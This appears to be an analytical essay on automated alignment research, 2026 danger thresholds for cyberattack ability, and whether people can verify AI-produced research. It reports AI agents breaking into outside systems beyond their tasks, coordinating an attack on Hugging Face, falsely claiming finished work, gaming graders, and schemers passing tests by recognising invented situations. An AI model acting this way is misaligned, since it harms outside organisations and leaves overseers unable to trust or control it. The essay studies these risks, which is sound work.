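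Leike told Filan that the goal was to automate 99% or more of the tasks, which goes well beyond OpenAI's higher threshold of a fivefold speed-up. A model would need to do only 80% of the work to produce that speed-up, if nobody had to check its output. A model that could do 99% of alignment research could probably do at least 80% of the work of making AI more capable, although a shortage of computing power might still hold progress back.

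When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company typically has to protect it better or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may still be able to use the model, and crossing a threshold does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. But a company that follows Leike's plan should expect its models to cross thresholds in its own framework by the time it has an automated researcher.

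Anthropic may already have reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

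METR had been less satisfied with the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic's tests have also become less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure their ability. GPT-4's failures on easy tasks had been reassuring, but a model that passes every available test might be slightly more capable than the hardest one requires, or far more.

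### Misuse in 2026

Hacking is the danger that testers have measured most directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

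AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

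Some conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Even so, the models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, whereas a model that METR had been testing that June had no successes, which is a very large change in a few months.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It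 later rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that rating.

Tests by the security company Irregular were more mixed. One suite measures whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. An attacker who can make many attempts could still use a model that fails most hard challenges.

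The pace had been picking up for some time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on cyber tasks, measured at 80% reliability, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI later reported that newer models had exceeded its earlier trends.

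If OpenAI's rating is right, the Astra models are past the danger threshold for this kind of misuse, and public safety now depends on their safeguards. These have improved. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, but OpenAI has further protections, including monitoring of high-risk accounts.

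The date for biological weapons is earlier and much less certain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with a basic scientific education. This was a precaution, and Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Even so, the company now depended on its safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it.

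### Models acting against their developers

ARC tested what a model could do if it tried. To estimate the risk from a model, a company also has to judge whether the model would try and whether anyone would stop it.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it very robust. That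 is a big advance on the agents of 2023, none of which could finish installing a language model on a server.

Agents have since caused real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. These cases are better evidence of ability than of motive, since Claude was doing what the test asked and had been misinformed about the targets. One of the four, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

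Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's own tests is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about internet access, because AISI had deliberately enabled it. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In July, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that these agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

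In 2023 Leike said that GPT-4 could not break out of OpenAI's computers. Three years later, agents at two companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into outside organisations. Agents would need more ability than that to survive afterwards, with people looking for them and able to switch them off.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It supported the "low" rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes.

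In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as a best guess, but partly for different reasons. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

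The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but asked only for minor changes, which Jurkovic and colleagues say did not alter any of their conclusions.

Their reasoning is in effect that Anthropic's models had not yet reached the danger threshold for acting against their developers. This argument gets weaker with each more capable model. The risk report covered models up to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since. A model that can break into a hardened network has part of what it would need to escape from its developer, so the Zero Energy result makes it harder to make the same argument about the Astra models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

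If limited capability stops being the main reason for confidence that models are safe, companies will have to show that their models would not try to do harm or that people would stop them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests.

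### What came first

Models became useful for alignment experiments with a trusted score by April 2026, and no experiment has yet shown them to be useful for conceptual research. The main dates are:

| Date | Usefulness | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leike's team finds GPT-4 not very useful | GPT-4 fails ARC's replication test |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon |
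| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 agents succeed at weak-to-strong supervision | Mythos Preview completes AISI's weakly defended network |
| July 2026 | | Anthropic's models have plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated AI research |
| December 2026 | | AISI reports that the Astra models have beaten its hardest network, in support of OpenAI's Critical rating |

Models became useful for alignment research only a few months before they became dangerous at cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 could carry out alignment experiments when it still got, on average, only halfway through an attack on a weakly defended network. By the end of the year, OpenAI's best models could break into a hardened one. For biological weapons the order may have been reversed, since Anthropic began taking precautions almost a year before the April experiment. But Anthropic took them because it could not rule out the danger,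 without having measured it, so nobody can date the danger properly.

Models also seem to have become useful before they became dangerous in the way MIRI and Carlsmith mainly had in mind, which is by acting against their developers. If METR's best guess is right, something like Carlsmith's window was open between April and July 2026, at least for research with a clear score. This conclusion covers only Anthropic's models under Anthropic's precautions, and even there METR had doubts about how well anyone could have detected a greater risk.

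For automated AI development, useful alignment research ability and dangerous ability appeared close together. The April experiment and the models that plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold were about three months apart. A long gap is unlikely because the frameworks set the limit at much the same skills that an automated alignment researcher needs.

Conceptual research is in a worse position. Theorists like Demski still don't have a model that can help with their arguments. The first one that can will probably be at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in other respects, including hacking, so whoever offers it will have to guard it against misuse from the start.

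## Whether people can check an assistant's work

If a model could help with conceptual research, people would still have to tell its good arguments from its bad ones. Leike's plan assumes that they can do this because judging alignment research is easier than producing it. If he is wrong, a model could match the best human researchers and still be of little use, since nobody would know which of its results to believe.

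### Leike's reasons

Leike made his fullest case in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He starts with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that many of these have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. One example is setting a thousand switches to satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding the right settings may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed answer only requires going down the list.

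He also gives more ordinary examples. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play. Buyers can compare two smartphones that they could never build. Companies can judge their employees with far less effort than doing the employees' jobs would take. If they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

He also gives counterexamples. It is easier to sign your name than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. People who buy nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label promises, because testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. Safety methods could be more like supplements than smartphones, and a team that adopts a bad one may notice nothing wrong for a long time.

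The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. For the papers rated highest, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

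Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that decided at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that a paper one committee accepts has a 54% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 25% by chance. So 12 hours of reading provides some information, but it is a weak basis for trusting any particular paper. Committees can also agree because they share a mistaken belief.

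Another of Leike's arguments is harder to dismiss. If people can't judge alignment research, then a human who solved the problem couldn't convince others either. A critic who trusts human research but not AI research therefore needs to explain the difference.

According to Carlsmith, people can evaluate work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it, and they usually do both. Someone reading a colleague's paper often has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get things right, not just to please the reader. Readers may lack that evidence about a model, and then they have to find more of the problems in the text itself.

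Leike acknowledged to Wiblin that someone reading a model's alignment paper might miss some of its flaws, and that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. In the 2022 essay he also questioned whether judging work stays easier than doing it when people can't try things out. A team that fears a model's code may contain an attack can't run it to check, and might find it quicker to rewrite the code from scratch. Work meant to deceive is harder still to judge. A malicious model could plant a hidden behaviour in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code.

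### Choosing from a million ideas

When Leike first proposed the plan in 2022, he wondered what the best of a million sampled ideas would look like. A model can produce that many, which no human team could. If judging ideas is much easier than producing them, a model whose ideas are mostly bad could still be useful, because people would throw out the bad ones. GPT-4 might then have been useful despite the garbage Demski complained about.

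Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good. A million samples then contain 100 good ideas and 999,900 bad ones. A reviewer who accepts every good idea and only 1% of the bad ones is far better than any real reviewer, but still accepts 9,999 bad ideas. Only 100 of the roughly 10,100 accepted ideas are good, so a team that picks one at random has a 99% chance of picking a bad one.

More reviewers can fix this if they make different mistakes. Here each reviewer has the same 1% error rate, and an idea survives only if all of them accept it:

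| Independent reviewers | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | about 1 | 99% |

If all three reviewers fall for the same bad ideas, the second and third remove nothing and the share stays at 1%.

Leike suggested picking the best idea, which works better than accepting or rejecting each one. Suppose the quality of the ideas and the reviewer's errors both follow bell curves of the same width. The idea the reviewer scores highest out of a million would then, on average, reach a quality that only about one idea in 3,400 reaches. Noisy judgement can therefore be very useful when there are many ideas to choose from. But this calculation assumes that the errors are random. If some bad ideas especially appeal to the reviewer, a search through a million ideas will find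 them.

Reading a million ideas at ten minutes each would also take one person more than 80 working years. A model would have to do most of the sorting, but GPT-4 could not reliably pick the winner from about 60 contest entries.

### Compelling but wrong

The paper by Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about systematic errors. They worry that the research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. They assume that the models are not scheming and so won't sabotage the research, and they set aside the possibility that the research fails and everyone knows it.

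In their version of the plan, work on each new model ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. It might be a long risk report or just one person's judgement. If the probability is high enough, the developer starts using the model, which then helps assess its successor.

A low estimate of risk is useful only if it is calibrated. Of the models given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. If the true figure is one in five, the developer will feel safe while taking a very large risk.

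Producing the assessment involves fuzzy tasks, some of which are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks, so asking more people doesn't help much. Most 19th-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, and a vote among them would have wrongly confirmed that it existed.

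One task of this kind is deciding what a test result shows about alignment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, deliberately misaligned small models, or measurements of a model's internal activity. Then they have to judge how far the results apply to the real model in real use. The other main task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

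### Why a model's errors may be harder to catch

People also make these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect a model's mistakes to be harder to find.

Training is the most important reason an assistant's errors are hard to catch. When people reward a model for research that looks right to them, it learns to avoid the errors they notice, and the errors that remain are mostly ones they don't. Leike had told Wiblin that developers want a model to learn not to make mistakes, but that human feedback is equally consistent with learning to avoid only the mistakes humans would find. A model can learn the latter without intending to deceive anyone.

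Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent that builds a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested could see from the filename what the test is for. Other obstacles to checking are that copies of one model tend to share their errors, that models can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and that a way to align superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

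These reasons aren't equally strong. There is already evidence for the one about training, since models often present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. They concede that many such errors are easy to catch now. Strange mistakes like the file name should become easier to catch once reviewers have seen a few. A team could also limit how much research it accepts and refuse to rely on arguments that nobody understands. Leike said in 2022 that people would have to discard anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate. These restrictions would make the model less useful but prevent some of the harm.

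The obvious remedy is to have AI help with reviewing, and CriticGPT was an early example. Filan suggested to Leike that this could fail in the same way, since people might accidentally train a critic to write criticism that only sounds good, then use it to train a second critic with the same fault. Leike called this a valid concern and said researchers could measure it.

Leike proposed comparing two versions of the same model. Researchers train one version to tell sound work from work with a planted flaw, and ask the other to write a critique. The gap between the flaws the first detects and those the second mentions measures how often the model can detect a problem but doesn't report it. Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this gap was surprisingly small in the models OpenAI tested, though it did not shrink as the models got larger.

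This is a good test for a model that is withholding something. It doesn't help in the case Bowkis and colleagues describe, where the model makes an honest mistake, because neither version of the model could identify the flaw.

### Two tests with the same flaw

Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 20% chance of being a schemer. Researchers have two tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing each. The new model passes both.

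If the tests fail independently, a schemer would pass both only 1% of the time. The chance that the model is scheming is then

0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) = 0.25%

or one in 400. But suppose both tests put the model in an invented situation and watch what it does, and the schemers that pass are those that can recognise invented situations. A schemer that passes one test will then pass the other too. The second test adds nothing, and the chance is

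0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

or about one in 41. With ten such tests, researchers who assumed independence would put the chance at one in 40 billion, and it would still be one in 41. Each test is exactly as accurate as the researchers thought. Their only mistake was to treat the results as separate pieces of evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all support a model's safety and all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others are not and can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Asking a model to choose the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the model's choice.

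Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, had raised this problem in a reply to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have good judgement. A field that relies on one model, or a few similar ones, loses much of that protection. Using models from several companies would restore some of it, though the companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

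### Learning from failure

Physicists eventually gave up the aether, after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Science can survive a lot of bad judgement if people keep testing the results. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because developers may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after they have deployed a misaligned model.

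This argument is too strong as a claim about all alignment research. Developers have learned a lot from the failures of models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and researchers learned to test methods on new data after the agents cheated on their scores in 2026. The argument applies to models that could do catastrophic harm, because people might not get a chance to learn from the first serious mistake. It resembles MIRI's argument about a first critical try, but it doesn't require a model with hidden goals to have helped with the research, since a sincere model and careful people could reach the wrong conclusion together.

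The harm from this mistake also depends on what happens afterwards. A misaligned model might first fail in a small way that people notice in time. Developers are more likely to learn from such a failure if they watch a new model closely and give it power slowly, so there is good reason to keep checking a model after it passes its assessment.

### What Leike's team can measure

In January 2026, a few months before the paper, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks would not necessarily block automated alignment research, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas. They can score work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered. Automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated red teaming measures how well safeguards contain a model that people don't trust.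 He suggested that in other areas researchers could write a detailed marking scheme, let models optimise for it, and rewrite it whenever the models found a way to cheat.

He admitted that his team didn't really know why its work on scalable oversight had helped so little with hard fuzzy tasks. The team's best guess was that models didn't benefit from reasoning about the answer on the fuzzy tasks it had labels for, so its techniques had little to improve.

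Leike also expects people to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is their own field. That seems right for most individual papers, but it is less reassuring when a thousand papers depend on one another.

Leike's list shows that models can do useful work before anyone solves the problem of fuzzy tasks. But researchers must still decide what the scores mean, which is itself a fuzzy task. Leike calls the automated audits "very imperfect", though they are the best measure his team has. He also expects the work to change once models do things that people no longer understand. Researchers would then be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

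In many tests, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making the model much more likely to do this. The company removed the data, and the final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that such awareness had only a minor effect on the progress his team measured. Ordinary research therefore found a flaw that could have affected many results at once. But researchers already suspected this flaw and had tools for detecting it inside the model, and the next one may be a flaw nobody has thought of.

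### Starting with what experiments and proofs can check

Carlsmith would start with the research that is easiest to check and use it to get better at checking the rest. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If a model writes one in a formal language, a simple program can verify every step, whether or not the model is honest. People still have to check the theorem itself, but that is usually far easier than checking its proof.

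Most of the research Carlsmith has in mind is experimental. He is cautiously optimistic that such research can get people as far as an expert-level automated researcher, without conceptual breakthroughs that experiments can't test. He also points out that the work people would have to judge at this stage would be no better than that of top human experts, which makes it much easier to judge than superhuman research.

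To learn whether a checking method works on fuzzy research, researchers need examples where they know the right answer, and these are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that a model hasn't seen, or questions that only experts can answer. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team looks for them with AI help.

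Leike had doubts about relying on experts. He told Filan that experts can be wrong, and that alignment researchers are few and expensive and often disagree. In early experiments at OpenAI, people who couldn't program tried to find faults in code with a model's help, but they didn't know what to ask it.

Carlsmith's plan is the best available answer for most individual results. But he accepts that any adequate case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk, which Bowkis and colleagues think people and models will get wrong. He hopes this step won't require much new conceptual work, so that people can do most of it themselves, and he doesn't claim that experiments can check it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to put these estimates together in the early stages of automation, so the two sides disagree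 less about the next few models than about later ones.

### Training a model to plan experiments

Researchers have also begun to train models on fuzzy research tasks directly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, to plan alignment experiments. Given a research proposal, Haiku had to describe the best first experiment in about 1,000 words. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for AI safety researchers.

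No program can score such a plan, and there were far too many attempts for an expert to grade them all, so a second copy of Haiku graded most of them. On its own, this worked at first, but Haiku soon learned to write plans that the grader rated higher and the expert rated lower. To prevent this, Ye and Benton regularly collected the expert's written comments on Haiku's latest plans and used them to train the grader to judge as the expert did.

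Training in which the expert graded everything raised the expert's scores by 18 points. Using the grader without corrections achieved 39% of that gain. With corrections, Haiku achieved the whole gain using about a tenth as many expert grades. Adding the expert's advice to the grader's instructions, without further training, was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. The expert's written comments also seem to matter. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to fool.

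The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model standing in for a human. The scores show how highly Opus rated a plan, not whether the experiment would have been informative. Even the reduced amount of grading may be too much for human experts. Full grading took on the order of 100,000 samples. A tenth of that is about 10,000, which would take one person about two and a half years at half an hour each.

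Ye and Benton limited their study to work that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge in full. For that kind of work, the method could greatly reduce the time needed for checking, which limits how much any assistant can speed up research. It doesn't resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues, because a grader that learns to judge exactly like an expert will also learn the expert's blind spots.

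### Does ability have to be verifiable?

The strongest part of the argument is about combining evidence. The calculation with two tests holds however capable or honest the models are, and none of the replies includes a way to find a shared flaw that nobody suspects. The claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is less certain. It is plausible for models that learn from human approval, but nobody has measured it on alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues say the failure could happen without estimating how likely it is.

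Leike is right that judging work is often easier than producing it. His plan depends on how much easier it is and whether the remaining errors are random. When agents at Anthropic looked for ways to make small models safer, researchers could test each method in several ways, so a bad method that passed one test could still fail another. Researchers have no comparable test for an argument that a model will keep behaving well once it has real power.

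A less accurate model can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are easier to detect. Suppose a project needs ten correct results, each building on the last. If a model is right 90% of the time but nobody can tell when it is wrong, the chance that all ten results are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a model that is right only half the time and a reliable test that catches every error, the team can retry each failed step and get ten correct results in about 20 attempts on average.

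The usefulness threshold is therefore a level of ability that people can verify, either by checking each result or by having good evidence that the model is reliable. The threshold differs by task. The agents of 2026 were past it for improving a trusted score, but a much more capable model might still be below it for judging whether its successor is safe. People can also lower the threshold by inventing better ways to check.

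A misaligned model can be capable enough to do harm whether or not anyone can check its work. If models keep improving faster than people's ability to check their work, the danger they pose will grow faster than their usefulness for alignment research.
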